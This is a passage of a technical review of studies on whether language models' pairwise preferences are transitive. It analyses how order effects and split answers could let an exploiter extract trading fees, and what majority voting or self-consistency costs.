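The mixture of rankings had more violations than transitive majorities, but it was generally better supported for every model except Llama 3 70B Instruct. This is partly because of how Bayes factors work. If all sets of choice probabilities are equally likely before the experiment, about 12% have transitive majorities and 5% fit a mixture. Data can raise either share to at most 100%, so the Bayes factor can reach about 8 for transitive majorities and 20 for a mixture. When the answers clearly fit both conditions, the mixture therefore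 gets the higher Bayes factor.

A good fit to the mixture doesn't show that a model's answers are at all reliable, since a model that flips a coin for every choice fits it too. A model that always picks the gamble listed first would look much the same, because pooling the two orders gives each gamble exactly ten of the 20 answers. Either behaviour could partly explain why the base models' answers consistently favoured the mixture.

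Song and colleagues illustrate their pooled data with cases in which one gamble is chosen 20, 10, 16 and 12 times out of 20. If these proportions were the true choice probabilities in every prompt, the fee rates for trading between the two gambles would be 0, 0.50, 0.32 and 0.48. All four counts are compatible with transitive majorities.

Twenty answers are often enough to tell which option a model chooses more often, but not to predict the loss. If it chooses one option 16 times out of 20, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.09, so the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.98. The fee rate would be about 0.47 at a probability of 0.62 and 0.04 at 0.98. The appendix also lists one of the ten seeds twice. If that list is accurate, two of the 20 answers for each pair are copies, which makes the effective sample slightly smaller than 20.

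### Larger inconsistencies in sets of fifty items

Five gambles are a small set, and they vary in only two respects. Chawla and colleagues used 50 items in each of four tasks. In three of them, they asked seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. The fourth task came from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should sacrifice when it can't avoid a collision.

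Chawla and colleagues asked models to choose between two items at a time, covering all 1,225 pairs of fifty items. They asked about each pair in four wordings, with the items in both orders, and sampled several answers to each version. They labelled the items with randomly chosen letters instead of A and B, so a preference for one letter wouldn't systematically favour any item. When a model reasoned before answering, they recorded only its final choice.

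Their test looks for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. They ranked the items by how often each one won against all the others. For every set of three, with A ranked highest and C lowest, they then measured how far P(A over C) fell short of the larger of the other two probabilities:

shortfall = max{P(A over B), P(B over C)} − P(A over C), or zero if this is negative.

With probabilities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, the shortfall is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. Some shortfalls will appear by chance even if the condition holds, because each probability is an estimate. To allow for this, Chawla and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets in which the chance of winning depended only on the gap between two items' average win rates. The real answers had a significantly larger average shortfall than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and task. The excess remained when they analysed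 each wording and order separately, so it didn't come from pooling different prompts.

The size of the excess varied greatly. The median across the eight combinations of wording and order was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. It was 2.6 points for GPT-OSS 20B on the Moral Machine and 1.2 for the same model on jokes, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With this much data, even a very small departure can be statistically significant.

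A violation of strong stochastic transitivity doesn't make the majority preferences cyclic, and single answers can still be reliable. Suppose a system prefers A to B with probability 0.99, B to C with probability 0.99, and A to C with probability 0.95. The shortfall is 0.04, which is larger than the average excess for GPT-OSS 20B, but the system still follows its ranking at least 95% of the time on every pair.

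Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with independent noise can explain the answers. That conclusion needs a qualification, because strong stochastic transitivity follows only if the noise is of the same kind for every item. They include the fit by Mazeika and colleagues among the models that make this assumption, but that fit lets some items have more noise than others. For example, let A, B and C have mean scores of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 10. Then

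- P(A over B) = Φ(1 / √0.5) ≈ 0.92,
- P(B over C) = Φ(1 / √100.25) ≈ 0.54,
- P(A over C) = Φ(2 / √100.25) ≈ 0.58.

Strong stochastic transitivity would require the chooser to pick A over C with probability at least 0.92. The chooser falls well short of this, even though its mean scores form a single ranking and its majority preferences are transitive. The shortfalls could therefore partly reflect the model scoring some items less consistently than others.

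One of their examples does seem to be a majority cycle. On the Moral Machine, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. If it gave each of these answers more than half the time, its majority preferences form a cycle. Taking a majority vote over many answers would only make the model follow this cycle more reliably.

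Chawla and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a violation, and 50 items make 19,600 triplets, so it shows that such cycles can occur but not how common they are. Their violation rates for strong stochastic transitivity don't help much in estimating this, because many violations involve no cycle. They also report different rates for DeepSeek-R1 14B on city populations, an average of 5.7% of triplets in the main text and 42% in an appendix. The two figures may use different criteria, but neither is a safe basis for an estimate.

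### Several rankings with noise in each

To explain the shortfalls, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five components, each with its own scores and its own noise:

P(X over Y) = Σ_k π_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(θ_k(Y) − θ_k(X)))].

For each answer, the fitted chooser picks component k with probability π_k. It then flips a fair coin with probability α_k, and otherwise follows a Bradley–Terry model with scores θ_k. The coin flips allow for cases where a language model picks an option at random instead of judging between the two.

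A mixture has more parameters than a single set of scores, so it could fit the data better without predicting new choices any better. To check this, Chawla and colleagues repeatedly hid a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and predicted the hidden choice probabilities. In most combinations of model and task, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. It improved on the single model most in the Moral Machine and half-lives tasks, and little or not at all in tasks where one component was nearly enough.

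Chawla and colleagues summarise the component weights by an effective number of components, exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k), which equals 2 for two components with equal weights. For human answers to the Moral Machine, weights of 59%, 26% and 15% give about 2.57. Gemma 4 31B had an effective number of 1.00 on three tasks but 3.12 on jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B reached 4.89 on the Moral Machine, close to the maximum of five, but this figure may be unreliable because the fitting method became less accurate when they tested it on artificial data with five known components.

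Noise that affects different items in related ways could also explain the results, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish it from a mixture of several rankings. They also haven't confirmed the components independently, for example by checking whether a model's written reasoning changes when its answer comes from a different component.

The number of components is also a poor guide to how much single answers vary. A component can be very noisy, so a model with only one may still answer almost at random. For half-lives, three models had an effective number of 1.00, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that such models lack the relevant knowledge and fall back on a single uninformative ranking. Two components, however, cause no variation on pairs where they agree.

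When components disagree, a single answer can be close to a coin flip, even on a factual question. Denver is the nineteenth-largest US city. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, two components with weights of 29% and 12% rank it third of the 50 cities in the task, while the dominant component ranks it forty-first. Suppose each component always followed its ranking, all of them ranked the same other city twentieth, and any small components agreed with the dominant one about Denver. Asked which of the two cities is larger, the model would then pick Denver 29% + 12% = 41% of the time. If the cities were items to trade, the fee rate would be 2 × 0.41 × 0.59 ≈ 0.48.

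### Reading choice probabilities from a model's scores

An experimenter can calculate an open-weight model's choice probabilities for one-token answers from its raw scores, without drawing samples. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures its risk. One portfolio might offer 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Buchanan and Foster recorded the raw scores for the seven open-weight models and estimated the probabilities for most of the proprietary ones from repeated answers.

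They presented each pair in both orders and averaged out the effect of position before testing transitivity. The test takes sets of three portfolios in which the model prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, or the reverse in both cases. It counts how often the model's choice between the first and third is consistent with the other two choices. Coin flips would score 0.5. Four models scored 1.000, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and the lowest score was 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

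Buchanan and Foster also estimated how strongly the scores respond to a better portfolio. They gave a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, the value

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where β is the model's aversion to risk. They then fitted the difference between the raw scores of two portfolios as κ times the difference in V. At a temperature of 1, with the effect of position averaged out, the choice probability is

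P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(V(A) − V(B)))).

V is measured in percentage points of return, so if portfolio A is worth one point more than B, the model picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−κ)). For the model to pick A with probability 0.9, A must be worth ln(9)/κ, or about 2.20/κ, points more than B. The table applies these formulas to four of their estimates.

| Model | κ | Chance of picking a portfolio worth one point more | Difference needed for 90% | Transitivity score |
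|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 81% | 1.5 points | 0.968 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 65% | 3.5 points | 0.983 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 54% | 13.6 points | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 51% | 56 points | 0.994 |

The most decisive of these four models has the lowest transitivity score. Llama 3.1 8B is almost perfectly transitive, but when it is sampled once on two similar portfolios, it picks the better one only slightly more often than the worse one.

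Even the most extreme pair doesn't produce a reliable answer from Llama 3.1 8B. The best portfolio in the experiment offers 18% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the worst offers 2% with a standard deviation of 55%. With the estimated β of 0.009, their values are

- 18 − 0.009 × (100 + 324) ≈ 14.2,
- 2 − 0.009 × (3,025 + 4) ≈ −25.3.

The best and worst portfolios differ by about 39.4 points. Multiplying by 0.039 gives a score difference of 1.54, so the model picks the best portfolio over the worst only about 82% of the time. Listing order changes this by a few percentage points at most, since the model picks one label only about 58% of the time when both portfolios are identical. The fitted values put the choice probability for every pair in the experiment between 0.1 and 0.9, but the fit isn't perfect, so the actual probabilities for a few pairs might fall outside that range.

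These estimates also indicate how much an exploiter could take. With logistic noise of scale t, an exploiter who sets the best fees can take at most about 0.28t per offer, where t is 1/κ in points of return. If a model treated a fee as an equal reduction in V, the maximum loss per offer would be 0.28/1.482 ≈ 0.19 points for Gemma 4 31B and 0.28/0.039 ≈ 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody has tested whether the models would treat fees this way.

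The figure for Gemma 4 31B is probably too optimistic, because it leaves out the effect of position. When the two portfolios were identical, the model chose the same label almost every time. On close calls, its answers to a fixed prompt may therefore be very steady but depend mostly on which portfolio comes first.

To predict losses across many kinds of decision, an operator would want to know what share of pairs have choice probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, but none of these studies appears to report it. Wasson and colleagues come closest. They found transitive majorities in 36 of 60 sets of moral choices, but high certainty on every pair in only 8. A set fails the certainty test if even one pair is undecided, so the share of undecided pairs could be much smaller than the share of sets that fail.

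### Which models the evidence covers

Much of this evidence comes from old models. Song and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Llama 3, which Meta released in 2023 and 2024, and the models in *Utility Engineering* date from the same two years. The 2026 studies include GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. None of these studies covers the strongest models available in October 2026, although other researchers may have tested those.

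If the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found has continued, current models' majority preferences should contain very few cycles. It is harder to predict how decisive their single answers are. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had more confident preferences on average, but an exploiter needs only a few pairs on which a model's answers are closely split.

Most of these experiments also required an immediate answer, whereas deployed systems often reason before they act. Reasoning could make answers steadier by helping a model identify which option is better. It could also add variation, because each draw may follow a different line of argument. Reasoning didn't eliminate the inconsistency in Chawla and colleagues' experiments, where DeepSeek-R1 14B and OLMo 3 7B reasoned before answering and still had significant shortfalls on all four tasks.

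## Repeated draws and changed wordings

A choice probability is defined for a single prompt. Many experiments on language models present each pair of options in several wordings, usually in both listing orders, and average the answers, so the majority they report is taken over both draws and wordings. A deployed system samples its answer to one particular prompt, and the majority answer to that prompt may differ from the majority in the averaged results.

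### Two sources of variation

Let p_w be the chance that one draw picks A over B under wording w, and let p̄ be the average of p_w over all the wordings in an experiment. The variance of the pooled answers splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_w(1 − p_w) + variance of p_w.

The first part measures how much draws on the same prompt disagree, and the second measures how much p_w varies across wordings. Two models can both have p̄ = 0.5 and a total variance of 0.25, but in different parts. A model that flips a coin has p_w = 0.5 in both listing orders, so all its variance is in the first part. A model that always picks the option listed first has p_w = 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so all its variance is in the second part.

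An exploiter can't control the random draw, but whoever writes an offer controls at least some of its wording. For each offer, the exploiter can therefore choose the wording that makes the system most likely to accept. Let a be the highest chance, over the available wordings, that a system holding A accepts B, and let b be the highest chance that a system holding B accepts A. Trading back and forth then brings in fees at the rate

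2 / (1/a + 1/b).

With one fixed wording, a and b add up to 1, so the rate can't exceed 1/2. If the exploiter can switch wordings, a and b can both be 1, and the system pays on every offer.

### A system that always picks the option listed first

Suppose a purchasing system runs at temperature zero and chooses between two nearly equal cloud contracts, with a one-dollar fee for each switch. It always picks the contract listed first in the prompt, so the amount it pays depends entirely on the order in which the contracts are listed.

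| Order in the prompt | Long-run fees per offer |
|---|---|
| A always first | 0 |
| The contract it holds always first | 0 |
| Random order | 0.5 |
| The offered contract always first | 1 |

The system looks indifferent when its answers are pooled over both listing orders, but an exploiter who always lists the offered contract first collects $1,000 over a thousand offers. Majority voting doesn't prevent this loss, because a hundred draws on the same prompt all give the same answer.

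A transitivity test that always lists the options in the same order wouldn't reveal that the system's preferences depend on that order either. With three contracts, an experimenter who always lists them alphabetically finds the ranking ABC, and one who always lists them in reverse finds CBA. Every probability is 0 or 1 in both tests, so both sets of answers satisfy high certainty, strong stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. None of these conditions limits the loss if the exploiter can choose the order.

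The operator's software may instead list the options in the same order every time. A template that puts the held contract first stops this system from trading at all, but it would make a system that always picks the second option pay every time.

GPT-4o comes close to this example. When Mazeika and colleagues asked it to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option had that label. It picked the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. They interpret the constant "A" as indifference, and support this by showing that fitted utilities predict other choices markedly better when the fit averages over both orders. But averaging would also help if a habit of answering "A" were hiding a weak preference, so the better predictions don't establish that the model is indifferent.

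Charging a fee for swaps would help show whether the model is indifferent, since an indifferent model should refuse any swap that costs money. If the model keeps choosing the first-listed option over a range of prices, from L to H dollars, an exploiter can buy the car from the model for L, listing the money first, and sell the car back for H, listing the car first. Based on the three sums, L is between $1,000 and $3,000 and H is between $3,000 and $10,000. If the model treated a swap like a plain choice, the profit per round trip could range from almost nothing to almost $9,000.

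Pairs without a clear preference may be common. *Mind the Gap*, a 2026 study of how question formats affect models' preferences, let 24 models also answer "equal preference" or "depends". It reports that they gave one of these neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the questions about their stated preferences. A forced choice between two options hides the lack of a clear preference.

Pooling results over both orders can also hide a clear preference. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), which tests whether language models favour text by other language models, found that GPT-4 picked the first-listed item 74.68% of the time when choosing between products. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model picks the first item 80% of the time and the machine-written text in 90% of the remaining cases. Over both orders, the model picks the machine-written text only 58% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9).

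If the two texts were items to trade, the pooled probability of 0.58 would imply 2 × 0.58 × 0.42 ≈ 0.49 fees per offer. But the model picks the machine-written text with probability 0.98 when it comes first and 0.18 when it comes second. If an exploiter always lists the offered item first, the model accepts the machine-written text with probability 0.98 and the other text with probability 0.82, so the exploiter collects 2 / (1/0.98 + 1/0.82) ≈ 0.89 fees per offer.

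### How much reordering adds to repetition

Separating the two kinds of variation requires repeating identical prompts as well as changing them. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,700 multiple-choice exam questions. It compares eight requests in the original order with eight in varying orders, and counts how often a model changed its answer at least once.

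The six models that generate text often changed their answers when the same request was repeated. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so on 17% of the questions and GLM-5.3-Flash on 58%. Reordering the options raised the six models' rates of changed answers by only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points.

Twelve models built to select from a list without writing any text gave the same answer to all eight identical requests on at least 91.9% of the questions, but reordering the options raised the share of changed answers by 36.3 to 68.5 points. One of them, AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, never changed an answer while the prompt stayed the same, so a vote over identical prompts would always have been unanimous, yet it changed more than a third of its answers when the options were reordered.

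*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar gap in a model that doesn't generate text. On cybersecurity questions, 9.2% of the answers varied across four identical requests, and 37.4% varied across four rotations of the options. When the experimenters shuffled the letters separately, the model favored both the first position, which it chose 30.5% of the time, and the letter A, which it chose 31.2% of the time. With four options, an unbiased chooser would pick each 25% of the time.

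Some models are less sensitive to order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared repeated and reordered questions for three closed models that replied with one letter. Two of the models changed their answers about as often when questions were reordered as when they were repeated, and the third changed its answers somewhat more often when they were reordered.

Order is only one part of a question's wording. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), a study of moral judgments, found that when the question named a different term, models' choices between labels differed 27% of the time, compared with 8% for their judgments in free sentences.

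The exam results don't apply directly to trades. An exam question has a right answer, which a model may pick wherever it appears in the list. When two contracts are nearly equal, the model has less reason to pick one over the other, so the order could have more influence.

### Moral comparisons in two listing orders

Wasson and colleagues tested questions without an agreed answer, using one-sentence descriptions of seven kinds of moral violation, such as physical cruelty, disloyalty and unfairness. In one, a woman swerves her car to run over a squirrel, and in another, a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team. The descriptions came in six blocks, from the most to the least severe, with one violation of each kind per block.

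Seven violations make 21 pairs. For each pair, the prompt asked which situation was morally worse and told the model to reply with only 1 or 2. Wasson and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities for each of five models. They turned reasoning off and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" from the model's distribution over the first token. Each probability is therefore for one fixed prompt at a temperature of 1 and has no sampling error.

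| Model | Transitive majorities | High certainty | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Chance would produce transitive majorities in far fewer than 36 sets. With seven options, only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of majorities (0.24%) are transitive.

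DeepSeek is the clearest example of a system with a consistent majority ranking but unreliable single answers. In each of its nine transitive sets, at least one pair has a majority below 90%. If the two violations in that pair were tradable items, an exploiter could trade back and forth between them without changing the prompt and collect a fee on more than 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of offers. The same holds for 28 of the 36 transitive sets across all five models.

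Reversing the listing order changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons (five models with six blocks each). In eight of those 26, the majorities were transitive in one order but not in the other. Of the four unchanged comparisons, two had the same cycle in both orders and two, both from GPT-5.2, had the same full ranking.

The size of the change varies greatly between models. Both orders produced a ranking in 14 blocks, and comparing the two rankings shows how many of the 21 majorities changed sides.

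| Model | Blocks with a ranking in both orders | Majorities that changed sides, by block |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 17, 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 18, 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 20 |

If the majority changes sides when the order is swapped, the model has favoured the same number, 1 or 2, in both orders. In these blocks, the answers of Gemini, Grok and Llama therefore depended mostly on the position of a violation, while those of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek depended mostly on the violation itself.

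Such a habit can itself produce transitive preferences. If every question lists its two options in the order they appear on one master list, a model that always picks the first option will reproduce that list as its ranking. This may explain some of the transitive sets from the three models whose rankings almost reversed.

In Grok's most severe block, the answers in the reversed order satisfied high certainty, so an exploiter who kept to that wording and traded between any two of the violations would collect at most 0.18 fees per offer. But 20 of the 21 majorities flipped when the order changed. On any of those 20 pairs, an exploiter who chooses the order can move the system one way with probability at least 0.9 and back with probability at least 0.5, which yields at least 2 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.5) ≈ 0.64 fees per offer.

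DeepSeek's choices are much more consistent, but an exploiter needs only one pair on which its choice reverses. Even at a temperature of zero, an exploiter who could choose the order would collect a fee on every offer for one to three of the 21 pairs in each of the four blocks above.

These figures come from treating judgments of wrongness as trades, but nobody holds a moral violation or pays to exchange it. Answers to a question about money might be more or less steady. Reasoning might also change the results.

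### Pooled rankings that match no single set

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair. After pooling, four of the five models had transitive majorities and probabilities that fit a mixture of rankings. All four placed physical harm first and disloyalty last, and nearly agreed on the order of the five violations in between. Most people in an earlier study by Regenwetter and others also put physical harm first and disloyalty last. From the pooled data alone, the four models would appear to share a stable moral ranking that resembles a human one.

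For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking doesn't match the ranking from any individual set. Wasson and colleagues name GPT-5.2 instead of Gemini, but their block-by-block results show GPT-5.2's pooled ranking in its fourth block, in both orders, and Gemini's in none of its 12 sets. A single-sample system built on any of these three models would therefore not have followed its pooled ranking in any of the tested conditions, even at a temperature of zero.

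If every set of answers fits a mixture of rankings, their average does too, because averaging is equivalent to picking a set at random and then drawing a ranking from that set's mixture. The average can also fit a mixture when the individual sets don't. Gemini's pooled answers fit one, although none of its 12 sets does.

Averaging can create or remove transitive majorities. Wasson and colleagues give two sets of probabilities for A over B, B over C and A over C. The first set is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, which gives the ranking ABC. The second is 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which gives BCA. Their averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

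Llama 4 is a real example of this. Four of its sets had transitive majorities, and its worst set had five cyclic triples. Its pooled majorities had 11 cyclic triples out of 35, more than the 8.75 that coin flips would produce on average. A likely reason is that opposite answers in the two orders cancelled out, leaving many averages so close to one half that small differences decided the majority.

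### Whether the answers come from several rankings

Wasson and colleagues found little evidence that models draw their moral judgments from several rankings, since a mixture fitted only 13 of 60 sets. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures to choices among 50 items and found that the mixtures often predicted a model's answers better than a single set of scores did.

Part of the apparent conflict comes from terminology. Both papers report failures of "random utility" models, but Chawla and colleagues use the term for models with one fixed score per item and independent noise of the same kind, whereas Wasson and colleagues use it for any mixture of rankings. The alternative Chawla and colleagues propose is also a random utility model in the wider sense, because both Bradley–Terry noise and coin flips are equivalent to drawing rankings at random. If their model were exactly right, its choice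 probabilities would pass the test that most of the moral sets failed.

However, the two studies used very different standards. Wasson and colleagues checked whether all 21 probabilities fitted a mixture almost exactly. At least three of the eight high-certainty sets failed, although a chooser that always followed a set's ranking would match each of that set's probabilities to within 0.1. That chooser is a mixture with all its weight on one ranking, so a set can fail the test while being close to a mixture. Chawla and colleagues compared only prediction errors, so a mixture could predict better than a single set of scores and still be slightly wrong.

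Pooling could also have favoured the mixtures. Chawla and colleagues fitted them to answers combined over four wordings and both listing orders, and some of the rankings they found may be specific to particular wordings. For example, two of their four prompts for jokes gave the model the role of a professional comedian. It might rank jokes differently in that role, even if its ranking never changed between draws on the same prompt. They also checked each wording and order separately, but only for strong stochastic transitivity, not for whether a mixture still fits better.

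A habit of picking the first option is less likely to explain the extra rankings, because after pooling it looks like the coin flips their model already allows for.

Reasoning may explain some of the difference, because several of the models that Chawla and colleagues tested reasoned before they answered. But Qwen 2.5 14B, which answers directly, also had 4.48 effective components when it compared half-lives. The two studies share no model or task, so these explanations are hard to separate.

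Someone could test the effect of pooling by fitting a mixture to repeated answers under one wording and one listing order, and measuring how far the probabilities lie from the closest mixture. Wasson and colleagues have published their 60 sets of probabilities, so that distance can be measured for their models without questioning them again.

Whether the rankings change with the draw or with the wording matters more to an operator than whether a mixture fits. With a fixed wording, the limit on the fee rate is only slightly lower for a mixture than for transitive majorities. An exploiter has to wait for a favourable ranking if rankings change between draws. But if they change with the wording, the exploiter can choose a wording that produces a favourable ranking for each offer, and the fee rate can reach 1.

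## Taking a vote at each decision

A voting system uses the same prompt for every draw, so voting evens out chance differences between draws but does not remove any effect of the prompt's wording. For a given wording, the system's losses depend on how many draws it takes and how evenly they split.

### How many draws a vote needs

Take P(A over B) = 0.7 again. A vote of five goes wrong when at most two of the five draws pick A, which has probability

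10 × 0.7² × 0.3³ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.132 + 0.028 + 0.002 ≈ 0.16.

If a vote goes wrong with probability e, an exploiter trading back and forth collects 2e(1 − e) fees per offer on average. The same formula applies to single draws.

| Draws per vote | Chance the vote goes wrong | Fee rate | Saved per extra draw, at $1 a fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 | |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 3.7 cents |
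| 11 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 2.1 cents |
| 21 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.9 cents |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. Going from 11 draws to 21 is worth it only if a draw costs less than about 0.9 cents and an exploiter is present.

Close pairs need far more draws. At P(A over B) = 0.55, the number of votes for A out of 101 has a mean of 55.6 and a standard deviation of 5, so A loses the vote about 16% of the time and the fee rate is still 0.26.

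For any number of draws n and any p = P(A over B) above one half, Hoeffding's inequality gives

chance the vote goes wrong ≤ exp(−2n(p − 1/2)²).

The error shrinks exponentially in n, but the rate depends on the square of the margin. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) states the same result in terms of the gap Δ between the two leading answers, which is 2p − 1 when there are two options. To keep the error below δ, 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ² draws are enough, and in the hardest cases a vote needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² draws. For an error of 1%, the formula gives 58 draws at p = 0.7 and 922 at p = 0.55, though about 30 and 540 are enough.

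### When the exploiter sets the price

The exponential bound applies to a pair whose split is fixed. An exploiter who sets prices can change the split by raising the fee on an attractive swap, or adding cash to an unattractive one, until the draws divide almost evenly, which is where a vote is least reliable.

Suppose, as before, that a single draw accepts a trade that looks like a loss of g dollars with probability 1 / (1 + e^(g/t)), where t is the scale of the noise. For small g this is roughly 1/2 − g/(4t). Among n draws, the share that accept has that mean and a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). The vote accepts when the share exceeds one half, which has probability

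Φ(−(g/(4t)) / (1/(2√n))) = Φ(−g√n/(2t)),

where Φ is the standard normal probability used earlier. The exploiter earns g times this per offer. Writing y for g√n/(2t), the takings are

(2t/√n) × y × Φ(−y).

The product y × Φ(−y) doesn't depend on n or t, and it peaks at about 0.17 when y is about 0.75. So an exploiter can earn at most about 0.34t/√n per offer on average. The earlier argument about loops still applies, because no single trade can bring in more than this on average. Here are the figures for t = $10.

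| Draws per vote | Best loss to impose per trade | Most the exploiter earns per offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.78 | $2.78 |
| 5 | about $6.50 | $1.46 |
| 21 | about $3.25 | $0.74 |
| 101 | about $1.50 | $0.34 |

Halving the loss takes four times as many draws. Draws also cost money, so there is a best size for the vote. If each draw costs c dollars, the total cost per offer is cn + 0.34t/√n, which is lowest at n = (0.17t/c)^(2/3). With t = $10 and draws at one cent, that is about 31 draws. The system then spends $0.31 on draws and loses up to $0.61 to the exploiter, for a total of up to $0.92 per offer, compared with $2.79 for a single draw. It also pays the $0.31 on every honest offer.

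### Self-consistency and its costs

Researchers call this kind of vote self-consistency. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it to improve accuracy in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 step-by-step solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems from Google's PaLM-540B model, ignored the reasoning and took the most common final answer. This answer was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% when the model wrote one solution using the most likely token at each step.

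The vote picks the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) treats the vote as an estimate of the model's distribution of answers, and finds that it matches the model's most likely answer nearly 100% of the time as the sample grows. If that answer is wrong, voting makes a right answer less likely than a single draw does. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared single draws with votes over 64 draws on 198 graduate-level science questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, the vote lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions, even though average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9%.

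To protect against a money pump, the vote has to match the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A purchasing system whose majority wrongly favours the worse contract will keep that contract rather than pay to switch back and forth. Keeping it may cost more than the switching fees would have, but that loss doesn't come from a money pump.

Most recent work finds that voting improves accuracy less than it used to. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, drew 15 solutions per mathematics problem from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points and used about 15 times as many tokens. The study was small, and it used a second model to pick the most consistent answer, whereas Wang and colleagues counted how often each answer appeared. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that going from one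 sample to eight added 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 for others, partly because the reasoning models had less room to improve.

Agents that take several steps also gain little from voting. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required searching through documents. A vote over three runs added between 0.1 and 2.0 points of accuracy at three times the cost. Mehta attributes the small gain to early wrong actions, which commit an agent to a bad path, so its runs tend to share the same mistake.

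None of this shows how much an operator would save in fees by taking a vote. Voting adds little accuracy when the draws agree, whether or not they are right, but a single-sample system would pay few fees in those cases anyway. Voting saves fees on pairs where the draws split, and splits are more likely when there is no right answer. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) is closer to this situation. Its simulated commuters take a vote over ten model queries each day. Without the vote, the broad pattern of behaviour stays the same, but one odd answer can affect the next day's choices and the conversation history, so deviations can build up. The paper describes voting as an optional way to gain stability at extra cost.

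Many operators could accept that trade. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 deployed systems. Two thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewed teams called running costs negligible next to those of the expert labour the systems replaced. These operators may still not take votes. The survey found a strong preference for simple designs, and a few of the teams ran voice agents that must answer at the speed of conversation.

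### Stopping early

A vote of 21 draws is decided once one option has 11 votes. Stopping then always gives the same result as taking all 21 draws, and at P(A over B) = 0.7 it takes 15.6 draws on average. *EMS* (2026) applies early stopping to a panel of different models, calling the most reliable first. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) gives an exact test of whether the remaining draws could still change the winner, for any number of possible answers.

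Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a more economical rule, which is to keep drawing until one answer is k votes ahead. With two options, the one that a single draw picks with probability p then wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

At p = 0.7 and k = 3, the vote takes an average of 6.4 draws, and the wrong option wins 7.3% of the time. With a fixed vote of 11 draws, the wrong option wins slightly more often.

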